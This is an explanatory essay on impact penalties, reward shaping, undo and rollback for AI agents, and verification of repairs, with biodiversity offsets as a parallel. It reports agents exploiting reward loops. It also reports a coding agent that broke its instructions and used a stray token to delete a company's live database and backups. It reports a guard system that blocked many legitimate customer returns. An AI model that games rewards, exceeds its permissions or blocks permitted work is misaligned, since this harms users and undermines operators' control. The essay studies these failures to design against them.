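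Agents do find such loops in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small gridworld to a goal. In one version, an agent received a bonus whenever its straight-line distance to the goal decreased and lost nothing when that distance increased. Stepping back and forth between two squares took six actions, including the turns, and earned up to 0.118 points. Repeating this forever, with a discount of 0.99 per step, is worth about 2 points, which is comparable to the value of reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned the task, and nearly all their test runs ended in loops. Most agents did learn it when distance was measured the same way but they also lost points for moving away.

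### A charge that the agent can get back

Penalizing an agent for moving away from a goal as well as rewarding it for moving closer is an example of *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this never changes which policy is best. Any other kind of bonus might change it, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures to other kinds of bonus. In one, an agent learning to ride a bicycle could collect its bonus by riding in circles.

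The same formula gives the refundable penalty in *All's Well That Ends Well*. If D measures how far a state is from the baseline, the designer can set Φ = −λD. At each step the agent then receives

λ × [D(old state) − γD(new state)]

Over two steps, with later rewards discounted, the middle state cancels:

[D₀ − γD₁] + γ[D₁ − γD₂] = D₀ − γ²D₂

The same cancellation happens at every later step, so over N steps the agent's total is

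λ × [D(start) − γᴺD(end)]

The sum of the penalties depends only on the starting and final states. If the robot starts and finishes with a clean carpet, both terms are zero, so it gains nothing from the penalty however often it dumps dirt and collects it again. If its actions carry any negative reward, repeating the cycle leaves it worse off. This holds only if the designer doesn't also reward the robot for collecting dirt, because that reward, g, is not part of the sum and the robot can still earn it on every round.

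Without discounting, γ is 1 and the agent pays only for the damage that remains at the end, as with any final-state penalty.

With discounting, the penalty for permanent damage also shrinks as the run gets longer. Suppose λ is 6, γ is 0.99, and the robot breaks a vase on its first step and never repairs it. The total penalty is 6 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 2.2 points after 100 steps, about 0.0003 after 1,000 steps, and zero over an endless run. The robot loses 5.94 points when it breaks the vase, but it gains 0.99 × (−6) − (−6) = 0.06 points on every later step because the potential stays at −6. After discounting, those gains eventually add up to the original loss.

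This follows from what Ng and colleagues proved. If a shaping reward never changes the best policy, it can't make an agent that would otherwise break the vase prefer to walk around it. A refundable penalty limits damage only when it departs from the theory by penalizing the final state of a finite run. *All's Well That Ends Well* does this by design.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, for tasks that end, the theory requires the potential to be zero in every final state. A designer who followed that rule would refund the penalty for all remaining damage when the robot finished. Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw a side effect of this rule in a gridworld where stepping into lava ended the run. The potential was negative everywhere except in final states, so dying produced an immediate gain. In the first 500,000 steps of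 training, agents with the straight-line potential died in 53% of runs, compared with 23% without shaping. Dying was never the best policy, but the agents took time to learn that. An agent with a refundable impact penalty might similarly learn to end its job as soon as it had done some damage.

The reward for repairing damage also has to match the penalty for causing it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the classical guarantee holds for a fixed potential, while the estimates behind modern reward signals often change during training. Suppose the robot loses 0.2 points for dropping dirt, and an update then raises the estimated harm to 0.5. If the robot gets 0.5 points back for collecting the dirt, it gains 0.3 overall. The designer can avoid this by recording how many points the robot lost for each item and giving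 back no more than that.

Taken together, these sums favour a per-step penalty with no reward for the repair itself, because a cycle then always costs at least λDτ.

### Profiting from expected damage

Developers can't usually earn money by destroying habitat and restoring it, since restoration is slow and they pay for it themselves. But they and others can profit from the rules less directly. In *Perverse incentives risk undermining biodiversity offset policies*, Gordon, Bull and colleagues (2015) described four such problems that they thought could arise even under soundly designed policies, but they didn't measure how common each one was.

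Averted-loss credits depend on the assumed rate of decline. *Locking in loss* found that the rates assumed in Australian offset policies were, on average, more than five times the recent rate of vegetation loss. The highest assumed rate was 4.2% a year.

A developer can gain by predicting that the site it destroys would have declined anyway, as well as by exaggerating the threat to the protected site. Pannell Discussions' *Environmental offsets 5 setting the baseline* (2025) considers vegetation cleared in 2025, with damage counted until 2045. The developer owes 20 years of vegetation if it would have stayed as it was, but the equivalent of only 15 if weeds and disease would have steadily reduced it to half by 2045. Nobody can check either forecast, because the vegetation is gone.

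Gordon and colleagues also worried that governments would cut back other conservation work. As the British Ecological Society's *Biodiversity offsetting* explains, a government that protects land or helps a threatened species recover leaves fewer threats for offsets to avert, and so fewer credits to sell. Volunteers may also do work for offset schemes, as some have in Australia, which saves developers the cost of labour. The last of the four problems is false confidence, because the public may hear an offset described as a gain for nature when at best it cancels a loss.

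An agent with a signed impact measure would have similar incentives. Suppose it earns a point each time it catches a vase that was about to fall from a loose shelf. Tightening the shelf would earn it at most one more point and stop vases from falling, so it earns more by leaving the shelf loose. It can do this without causing any damage itself, so a designer who checked only for damage caused by the agent would miss the problem.

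Gordon and colleagues recommended tying credits to measured trends in biodiversity. According to Maron, von Hase and colleagues in *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future*, English policymakers went further. They had seen the Australian schemes fail and chose a fixed baseline, under which developers can't earn credits for averting losses.

Fees can weaken the incentives too. In a scheme for koalas in South East Queensland, developers can restore habitat themselves or pay into a fund that the government spends on restoration. The British Ecological Society's *Does biodiversity offsetting work?* points out that the government then takes on the risk that restoration fails or costs more than expected. If the fee is too low, the public pays part of the development's cost.

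### Does permission to repair discourage avoidance?

Critics say that offsets give developers a "licence to trash" and so undermine the mitigation hierarchy, which puts avoiding damage first. Maron and colleagues found evidence for this criticism. In several Australian and North American systems that allowed offsetting, it quickly became more common than avoidance. Planners who can ask for an offset also have more room to negotiate, so they may approve projects they would once have rejected.

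In a 2019 study by Pascoe, Cannard and Steven, however, people planning a development used software that showed how much each layout would cost them in offsets. After trying several layouts, they submitted plans that would do substantially less damage to biodiversity than their first ones. In New South Wales and Florida, researchers found no association between the start of offset policies and changes in deforestation or development approvals. Some avoided damage probably goes unrecorded, because developers can drop a damaging plan before applying for permission.

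Bull (2026), in *Nature finance*, argues that governments and standard-setters are wrong to exclude offsets altogether. The European Union's criteria for sustainable investment have ruled out biodiversity offsets since 2023, and organisations that set environmental targets for companies have made similar decisions. Bull, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on perverse incentives, accepts that offsets have a mixed record and thinks their use should be limited. But some damage will continue, and the Global Biodiversity Framework, an international agreement to halt and reverse the loss of nature by 2030, can't succeed unless somebody makes up for it. The agreement mentions biodiversity offsets as a source of money, and they provided about $11.7 billion in 2022, possibly more than any other private source.

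Bull also argues that having to pay for an offset encourages developers to avoid damage, and that without offsets perhaps nobody would measure the losses. The first point makes economic sense, but Bull offers no new measurements of how much damage developers avoid as a result. The size of the effect must depend on the price and the previous rules. An offset requirement makes damage more expensive if developers could previously destroy habitat for nothing, but it makes damage possible if regulators would otherwise have refused permission. Much of the apparent conflict in the evidence may come from comparing offsets with different alternatives.

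A refund for repairs can lead an agent to cause damage it would otherwise avoid. Suppose a robot loses 1 point if it walks around a vase and none if it takes a shortcut and breaks it. With no impact penalty, it takes the shortcut. A 3-point penalty for breaking the vase makes it walk around instead. But suppose the designer refunds all 3 points when the robot puts an identical vase on the table, and the robot loses 0.5 points fetching one. Its total loss from breaking the vase falls from 3 points to 0.5, which is less than the 1 point it loses by walking around, so it takes the shortcut again.

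Penalizing the robot for each step without a vase can restore its incentive to avoid the damage. If the penalty is 0.1 points per step and fetching the replacement takes ten steps, the robot loses 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points by breaking the vase, which is more than it would lose by taking the detour. A faster robot might need only two steps and lose only 0.7 points. The designer would then have to raise the rate, or keep part of the original penalty no matter how quickly the robot replaces the vase.

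## Test what undo restores in software

A robot that breaks a vase can only replace it, but an agent that overwrites a file can put back an exact copy if somebody saved one. This makes software the easiest setting for reversing an effect instead of compensating for it. But an undo command restores only what the system recorded, and it can destroy work that other people did after the agent acted. Designers should therefore test the undo before they let an impact penalty treat an action as reversible.

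### Copies, inverse actions and compensating transactions

Suppose an agent at a furniture shop moves a delivery from 3 June to 10 June. It edits the text file that holds the drivers' schedule, changes the date in the orders database and emails the customer. An hour later, the shop discovers that the agent moved the wrong customer's delivery.

With *checkpoint and restore*, the system copies the file and the database before the agent starts, and puts the copies back if something goes wrong. Nobody has to work out what the agent did, because the copies replace everything. But if the shop took a dozen orders during that hour, restoring the database deletes them too. This method also can't unsend the email, since restoring the shop's mail folder would only remove the shop's record of sending it.

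A system can instead keep a *stack of inverse actions*. Each time the agent does something, the system records an action that would undo it, and it later runs these in reverse order. If the agent created a folder and then moved a file into it, the file has to come out before the folder is removed. For the delivery, the inverse actions write "3 June" back into the schedule and into one row of the database, so the new orders survive, but the email still has no inverse. The system must have saved the old date, because the command "set the date to 10 June" doesn't contain it.

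*Compensating transactions* deal with steps like the email. Databases normally group changes into a transaction, which takes effect as a whole or not at all. Until a program commits the transaction (makes it final), the database can cancel every change in it. A job that lasts for hours can't easily run as one transaction, because other users would have to wait for the data it is using. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job into a *saga*, a series of short transactions that take effect immediately, each with its own compensating transaction. If the third step fails, the system compensates for the second and then the first. Compensation may leave traces, such as a cancellation fee. For the email, the shop would send a correction.

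| Mechanism | Schedule file | Orders database | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and restore | Old file returns, later edits disappear | Old database returns, later orders disappear | Customer still has it |
| Inverse actions | Old date returns, later edits stay | Old date returns, later orders stay | No inverse exists |
| Compensating transactions | New entry corrects the date | New entry corrects the date | Customer gets a second email |

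Researchers have revived these designs for language-model agents. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans a job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services, keeps a stack of the actions it has taken. After each batch, it uses a severity score to decide whether to keep the changes or revert them.

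### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort an agent's actions into five classes by what recovery would take.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting the saved state back exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
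| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Never act without explicit permission |

An action counts as restorable only if it meets three conditions. The system must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever the agent acts for must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A change to the shop's schedule fails the last condition if an outside delivery firm has already read the new version and loaded its van for another address, even if the shop has a perfect copy of the old file.

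Researchers disagree about whether sending an email is irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi class sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four similar classes but count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Whether a correction works depends on what the email contained. It largely repairs a wrong delivery date but does nothing about a leaked salary list. An agent that can't distinguish these cases should treat both as irreversible.

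### When undo erases a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery on small text files. An agent edited a file, and in some tests someone else then edited it too. The researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit: restoring the whole saved original, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and using a *three-way merge*. A merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, then reverses the agent's changes and keeps everyone else's.

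| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Recovers the original | Recovers the original | Recovers the original |
| Colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops and changes nothing | Removes the agent's edit, keeps the colleague's |
| Colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops and changes nothing | Stops and changes nothing |

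Each result held in all four versions of the file, so restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight tests that included any. When the system failed to save the original, it did not apply the agent's edit.

The baseline determines whether an impact penalty would count the lost work. Suppose a file has two paragraphs. The agent wrongly changed one, a colleague changed the other, and the designer deducts 3 points for each paragraph that differs from the baseline.

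| What the agent does next | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the file alone | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Restores the whole file | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Merges | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent does best by erasing the colleague's edit, just as it did best by keeping the sushi from the customer. Under the stepwise baseline, it has no reason to repair anything. Only the initial-inaction baseline favours the merge, because the merged file is what would exist if the agent had never touched it.

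That reasoning assumes the colleague would have made the same edit anyway. If the agent wrote "10 June" in one paragraph and the colleague then wrote "invoice due 10 June, on delivery" in another, the merge would restore the delivery date and leave the invoice wrong. The two edits are in different places, so the software would report no conflict. Naiff and Goel's worry about reversing a change after other people have relied on it also applies to files.

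### Undo commands under test

Waghmare and Sufi also tested the undo commands of common software tools. Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code, stores each set of changes as a commit. The documented way to undo a commit is to move the branch back by one commit. This worked for an ordinary commit.

The undo did not fully work when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge. It restored the files and the branch but not the markers Git keeps to show that a merge is unfinished, so a programmer who then committed again would get an ordinary commit with no record of the merge. The undo also failed when a colleague had added a later commit. It moved the branch back by one commit, which removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on the disk. When the researchers checked beforehand whether the agent's commit was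 still the latest, the undo stopped and the colleague's commit stayed on the branch.

Tests on SQLite, a small database program, show why a designer can't judge an undo only by whether it restores the starting state. In one test, an agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table. The database matched its original state exactly, but the row was gone. In another, the database made the agent's update final before the tool had finished, so the usual command for cancelling a transaction had nothing to cancel. A more careful method worked. The system saved the old value and restored it only if the row still held the value the agent had written. When somebody else had changed the row in the meantime, the command left the newer value in place.

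Even closing a browser tab is only sometimes reversible, depending on the page and the browser. In the versions tested, reopening the tab restored text typed into a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

These demonstrations used small files and databases that the researchers built for them, with two to four versions of each. They show that an undo can fail in a particular way, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. The colleague's edit always came after the agent's and before the undo, so the demonstrations did not test simultaneous edits.

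The classification itself has weaker support. Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft labels for 536 tools that agents can call, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools that Sufi rated, 75 kept their draft label, 67 moved to a more serious class and six moved to a less serious one. The label "restorable" was the least likely to survive review, with only one of 31 tools keeping it. A review by one person, who was also an author, can't settle which labels are right, but a designer should be slow to accept that a tool's effects are exactly reversible.

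The classes also did not reduce how often an agent would have to ask for permission. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires approval before any change. In 29 recorded attacks where the researchers could identify the harmful action, their rules would have stopped all 29 for approval, while the simple rule would have stopped 18. All 11 extra stops came from treating what an agent reads on the web, and could then pass on, as a possible leak.

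### Scoring an action before the agent takes it

POLAR, the system built by Kang and colleagues, looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. A person first describes how each tool's effects could be undone, and gives each description a weight w between 0 and 1 for how reliable it is. The system then assembles a sequence of undo steps and scores each one:

- an exact inverse scores w
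- an inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise
- a compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss reflects what it can't recover, such as a fee
- an irreversible effect scores 0

The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. Suppose an agent wants to change an address and take a payment. The address change has an exact inverse, with a weight of 1. The agent can refund the payment, with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, so that step scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855 and POLAR allows both. If the plan also includes an irreversible email, the score drops to 0 and POLAR blocks it. Averaging would be less strict, because nine steps that score 1 and one that scores 0 would average 0.9 and pass.

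Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service jobs for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, using six language models. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The clearest gains were at the airline, where four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the shop, the score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked 150 returns and 103 exchanges by that model, many of which customers may well have wanted. An adaptation of SagaLLM, based on its list of compensations, did about as well as POLAR overall, beating the unprotected agent in seven of the 18 combinations.

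POLAR's gains may not have come from searching for undo steps. The airline's tool descriptions contained no exact inverses, so a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses refused practically every change. That version raised the score by 0.087 over its own comparison run, while the full system raised it by 0.080 in the same set of tests. Refusing nearly every change worked about as well as the full system, perhaps because weak models often changed bookings that they should have left alone. The benchmark scored completed tasks and didn't measure harm, so Kang and colleagues could not say how much damage POLAR had prevented. They also didn't check that any of its undo sequences would have worked.

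### Rewinding the agent and its files together

Rollback can also help an agent finish its work. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves a checkpoint every time the language model makes a decision. Each checkpoint contains the files in the agent's workspace and the agent's *context*, the running record of instructions, actions and results that the model reads. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint, write itself a note about what went wrong and start again from there.

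The researchers tested it on 82 long engineering tasks. With GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 62.2% to 87.8%. They also gave the agent another chance at 50 failed runs, starting from the broken state each had left. It completed 8% of the tasks when it carried on from that state and 30% when it could rewind.

Removing parts of the system shows what a checkpoint has to include.

| What the system does | Tasks completed |
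|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Restores files and context, keeps the notes | 87.8% |
| Restores context but not files | 43.9% |
| Restores files but not context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but discards the notes | 51.2% |

Restoring the agent's context without its files was worse than not rewinding at all. The context went back to an earlier point, but the workspace still contained the changes the agent had made since, so the agent was working from a false description of its files.

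One task shows the difference between reversing damage and compensating for it. The agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and leave six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent that couldn't rewind made new broken files. The library correctly rejected them, but their contents didn't match the originals, so the agent failed the task. An agent that started over recovered the original files but lost its repairs to the library, and failed in all 26 attempts. AgentRewind went back to just before the mistake, which restored the six files and kept the repairs.

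The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that other researchers built, where the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. The 82 tasks came from five existing benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, but a language-model agent rewrote them under rules that Zhuang and colleagues set. They involve many operations that ordinary tools can't undo, such as rewriting a project's history, which suits a system with checkpoints. However, every task also has a solution that needs no rewinding.

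An agent's notes can mislead it after a rewind. If the rewind removes a new catalogue, a note saying the catalogue is finished becomes false, though a note that a program overwrites broken files is still true. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps lasting knowledge separate from claims about the current state. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over the comparison methods.

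AgentRewind restores only the files in the workspace. It can't recall a network request or undo a change in someone else's system. The agent has to compensate for those effects instead, which involves some loss however clever the agent is. Zhai and colleagues studied this for users who change their minds partway through a job. Suppose an agent draws up a guest list, books a hall that charges £50 for cancellation and plans a menu around the hall's kitchen. The user then moves the party to another town. Their method finds the earliest action with lasting effects that conflicts with the new request, goes back to just before it, and undoes or compensates for what followed. The agent keeps the guest list, cancels the hall and plans a new menu, but it can't avoid the £50 charge.

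In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this method produced results about as good as starting over, and threw away 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

Few researchers have built anything that undoes effects outside the agent's own workspace. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one job to the next, and found only 27 that offered rollback of any kind. Those 27 include systems that only correct an agent's stored memories or undo a half-finished job. The survey describes reversing outside effects, such as payments and deletions, as even rarer. Benchmarks give researchers little reason to work on it, because the ones that test agents in changing environments check whether an action was right, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

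### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that supplies software to car-rental firms. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds and used an access token the agent had found that was meant for something else.

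PocketOS's agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked, and the company had backups. But TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the backups were on the same volume as the database, so the agent deleted both. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab on Railway's blog, reproduces the command, a single request to delete one volume.

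Recovery began with a three-month-old full backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* describes how Crane spent hours helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data but later restored it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours.

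In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the deletion was hard to recover from, since PocketOS could not get its recent data back without Railway. It could easily have been irreversible. After another customer deleted the wrong volume by hand earlier that month, a Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the same command performs an "immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period". PocketOS recovered its data because Railway had kept a snapshot that customers couldn't restore themselves.

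Recovering the data didn't make up for the 30 hours, which were an interim loss for PocketOS and its customers. The late recovery also caused the same problem as the colleague's edit. The snapshot would not include any bookings customers entered after the deletion, so simply restoring the snapshot would have erased them.

Railway already delayed some deletions by 48 hours, and it then extended the delay to deletions that programs request. The same mistake by the same agent would now be reversible for two days. A designer can't tell an action's class from its name, because the class depends on what the surrounding system keeps and for how long. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked Railway for the same kind of recovery. The reply was that this was a very different case, because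 Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of a whole volume.

Delaying an action can protect against mistakes that no undo command covers. A designer can have an agent do its reversible work first and leave emails, payments and deletions until the end. Suppose one of a job's ten steps is sending an email, and each of the other nine has a 5% chance of showing that the whole plan was wrong. If the email goes first, the agent has a 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, chance of having to send a correction. If the email goes last, the agent discovers all of those mistakes while it can still cancel the plan without the customer knowing. Some mistakes appear only after the job is finished, as at the furniture shop. Holding each email for two hours would have caught that one, but every other customer would have heard about their delivery two hours later.

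## Verify that the repair was made and lasts

A designer can give credit for repairs only if somebody can tell whether they worked. The floor-sanding robot that switches off an office's fire alarm might never switch it back on. It might switch it on but leave the detectors on one floor disconnected. Or the alarm might work at midnight but fail at 2 a.m. because of dust. An inspector at midnight would notice if the alarm was off and could find disconnected detectors by testing every floor, but would have to come back to discover the later fault. Ecological offsets fail in the same three ways.

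### Repairs that nobody made

Under a Canadian policy from 1986, developers who damaged fish habitat had to create or improve habitat in return, and each permit set legally binding requirements. Quigley and Harper, in *Compliance with Fisheries Act Section 35(2) Authorisations*, describe field checks on 52 randomly chosen permits from the 1990s. In 86% of cases, the developer had damaged more habitat than the permit allowed, created less than it required, or both. Two-thirds of the projects ended with less habitat than before. The policy still reduced the average net loss to 2,103 square metres per project, from an estimated 8,627 without the fisheries department's involvement.

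Some permits were hard to enforce because they contradicted themselves. In 37% of them, the areas in the text didn't match the attached drawings, which gave the developer more room to choose. The department's habitat staff spent only 1.7% of their time monitoring and 1.3% on enforcement. Projects that officials inspected in the field had fewer additional violations, though this is only a correlation. A later check of the department's Pacific files, Carter, Bonamis and colleagues' *2002-2006 Section 35(2) Pacific Region authorization file audit results*, found that half the projects achieved no net loss and that record-keeping and non-compliance still needed attention.

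*Lost Nature*, from the Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery, reports that researchers who visited 42 new housing estates in England found 53% of the ecological features that the planning permissions required, or 34% if street trees were excluded. Three-quarters of the bat and bird boxes were missing. These estates weren't subject to England's present 10% net-gain rule. They received permission after 2012, when national policy first called for a net gain, but before the current legal framework, according to the planners' professional body (RTPI, 2025).

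The 10% rule may have similar problems. *Hard questions, concrete solutions* (zu Ermgassen, 2022) examined plans submitted to six councils that had adopted such rules before the national one. Overall, the developers promised 20.5% more biodiversity units on 34% less open green space, because the remaining habitat was supposed to improve. They planned to deliver 95% of the units on land they managed themselves, where the councils had little power to enforce the improvements. Councils also had little money for routine monitoring, and guidance encouraged them to act only against "serious harm to a local public amenity", which probably wouldn't include a meadow with too few flowers.

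So most of the promised gains risked being unenforceable, though that doesn't mean most would fail. *Permanence Risks to Biodiversity and Nature-Based Carbon Offsets* (Dhond, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2026) cites later research that put more than a quarter of proposed units at high risk of non-compliance.

England has since closed part of the gap. The Local Government Association's *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) for Local Planning Authorities* states that a legal agreement must now secure all off-site habitats, and any significant ones on the development site, for at least 30 years. These habitats still have to be checked, but the National Audit Office's *Risks to the long-term effectiveness of new biodiversity net gain scheme* found in 2024 that the government had given councils no extra money specifically for monitoring or enforcing on-site gains, though they could charge fees under the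 legal agreements. The government also had no plans to monitor enforcement centrally.

Gill's *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026) reports that the rule has exempted most sites of 0.2 hectares or less since 6 August 2026, and that the government expects this to remove about half of the residential permissions previously covered. Major infrastructure projects were due to come under the rule on 2 November. Nobody yet knows how well it works, because developers have finished few projects under it, as Natural England's *Biodiversity Net Gain Evaluation Report* (2026) notes.

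### Repairs that fell short

Creating all the required habitat doesn't guarantee that it works. In *Effectiveness of Fish Habitat Compensation in Canada in Achieving No Net Loss*, Quigley and Harper compared 16 river projects with undamaged stretches of water, measuring algae, invertebrates, fish and streamside plants. They found a net loss of productivity in 63% of the projects, no net loss in 25% and a gain in 12%.

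Many of these developers had created too little habitat, so the researchers recalculated the results as if every project had replaced the same share of the damaged area.

| Habitat created for each unit damaged | Net loss | No net loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers actually created | 63% | 25% | 12% |
| 1 | 44% | 56% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 50% | 31% |

Missing area therefore explains some of the losses, but nearly half the projects would have fallen short even if the developers had replaced exactly the area they damaged. These shares are rough, because each of the 16 projects accounts for about six percentage points. They may also be too favourable, because rivers vary so much that the researchers could detect only large differences.

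*Compliance with and ecosystem function of biodiversity offsets* (Theis, Ruppert and colleagues, 2020), a much larger review, reached a similar conclusion. It scored 577 freshwater projects in North America and Europe on whether they met their legal requirements and whether the ecosystem worked. Projects that complied better usually worked better, but high compliance did not guarantee a working ecosystem. *Offsetting approved harmful anthropogenic impacts in the 21st century* (Theis, 2022) gives an example from California, where a road extension caused the loss of 0.58 hectares of wetland and the permit required 2.30 hectares of new wetland with native plants. The developer created 2.42 hectares and the planting succeeded, so the project complied fully, but a separate scientific assessment scored the new wetland at about 63 out of 100.

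Some regulators don't require the result they want. California's conservation banks sell credits for particular threatened species, but may have prevented more habitat gain than loss. *Inconsistencies and Underperformance in US Biodiversity Offsets Policy* (Verner-Crist, 2026) analysed 30 years of monitoring at 36 banks, covering four species. At 23% of the banks, nobody had ever recorded the target species, and 56% had no evidence of successful breeding. Most banks could sell their credits without showing that the species was present or had bred successfully.

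Monitoring at these banks was inconsistent, so surveyors may have missed some animals. That is unlikely to fully explain the low counts, because most banks for two of the species had few or no recorded animals despite extensive surveys. Banks for the other two species consistently provided occupied habitat.

### Repairs that did not last

Dhond and colleagues reviewed 137 studies of what can end an offset's benefits early. Studies from 2020 to 2025 mentioned fire most often, but over the whole period institutional problems came up most often, such as poor monitoring, missing data and developers who ignored their obligations. These counts reflect what researchers have written about and don't measure how often offsets fail.

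Many schemes stop monitoring too soon. Dhond and colleagues found that many biodiversity offset programmes monitor sites for only five years. In several American stream projects, the number of fish species had fallen back to its original level within seven years, so a regulator who approved them in the fifth year might have missed the failure. Even England's 30-year maintenance period can be too short. In the version of the metric that zu Ermgassen studied, the slowest habitats needed 32 years to reach their promised condition, so the developer's duty to maintain them may end before they get there.

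Carbon offsets show how insurance against such losses can run out. California requires forest owners who sell carbon credits to put some of them into a shared reserve, which replaces credits when trees burn or die. The reserve is supposed to last 100 years, but wildfires have already used up nearly a fifth of it.

Suppose 100 projects each earn 100 credits, sell 85 and put 15 in the reserve. If 15 projects fail completely, the other 85 still hold 8,500 good credits, exactly the number sold. If one fire destroys 20 projects, buyers are 500 credits short. A reserve works best when projects fail independently, but neighbouring forests tend to burn together.

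### Repair before damage, and credit after results

Finishing the repair before causing the damage avoids interim loss and also lets the regulator inspect the repair while it can still refuse permission. Habitat banks can do this, but their owners have to pay for land and planting years before they can sell anything. On-site gains usually can't come first, because the builders need the land.

A designer can sometimes apply the same rule to an agent, as with the sanding robot's portable heat detector. When no substitute exists, the robot should at least record the alarm's settings before changing them. Otherwise an inspector who finds the alarm disconnected on one floor can't tell whether the robot did it. The record has to be somewhere the robot can't change it.

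Regulators can also release credits gradually as a site meets measured targets, as they do for American wetland banks. This takes years of monitoring, and the California banks show that the targets have to include the outcome people want, such as breeding animals.

The equivalent for an agent is to keep penalizing it for the damage until an outside check passes. The robot loses 0.1 points for each minute without an alarm. Suppose it turns the switch after an hour, but a fuse has blown. If turning the switch ended the penalty, the robot would lose only 6 points even though the building had no alarm all night. If the penalty continues until somebody tests the alarm and finds it working, the robot has a reason to find the blown fuse.

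That rule creates a problem when the inspector comes late. If the test takes place at the end of the eight-hour shift, the robot loses 48 points whether it restored the alarm after one hour or after seven, so it has no reason to hurry. The designer can fix this by returning the points deducted between the repair and the test once the alarm passes, provided the alarm's own log shows that it worked throughout that time. A robot that restored the alarm after an hour then gets 42 points back and loses 6 overall. Since the robot can't get back more points than it lost, it can't profit by switching the alarm off again.

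### Bonds, reserves and later checks

A regulator can require a bond, which is money the developer gets back only if the habitat survives. Bonds and endowments also pay for repairs if the developer goes bankrupt, as long as the regulator sets them high enough. But they tie up money for a long time, and some landowners won't accept obligations that last for decades.

The designer of an agent could hold back part of the task reward until the alarm has worked for a week. The training simulation would have to include that week, or the agent would never lose reward for a repair that failed during it. Once people are using the agent, it may no longer receive any reward. Its operator would then have to withhold something else, for example by keeping the job open and refusing wider permissions until the later check passes.

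The closest thing to a reserve is a backup, which the operator should keep until that check is done. PocketOS stored its backups alongside its database, and a single event destroyed both. California's reserve has the same weakness, since one event could destroy both the reserve and what it insures.

### Who certifies the repair

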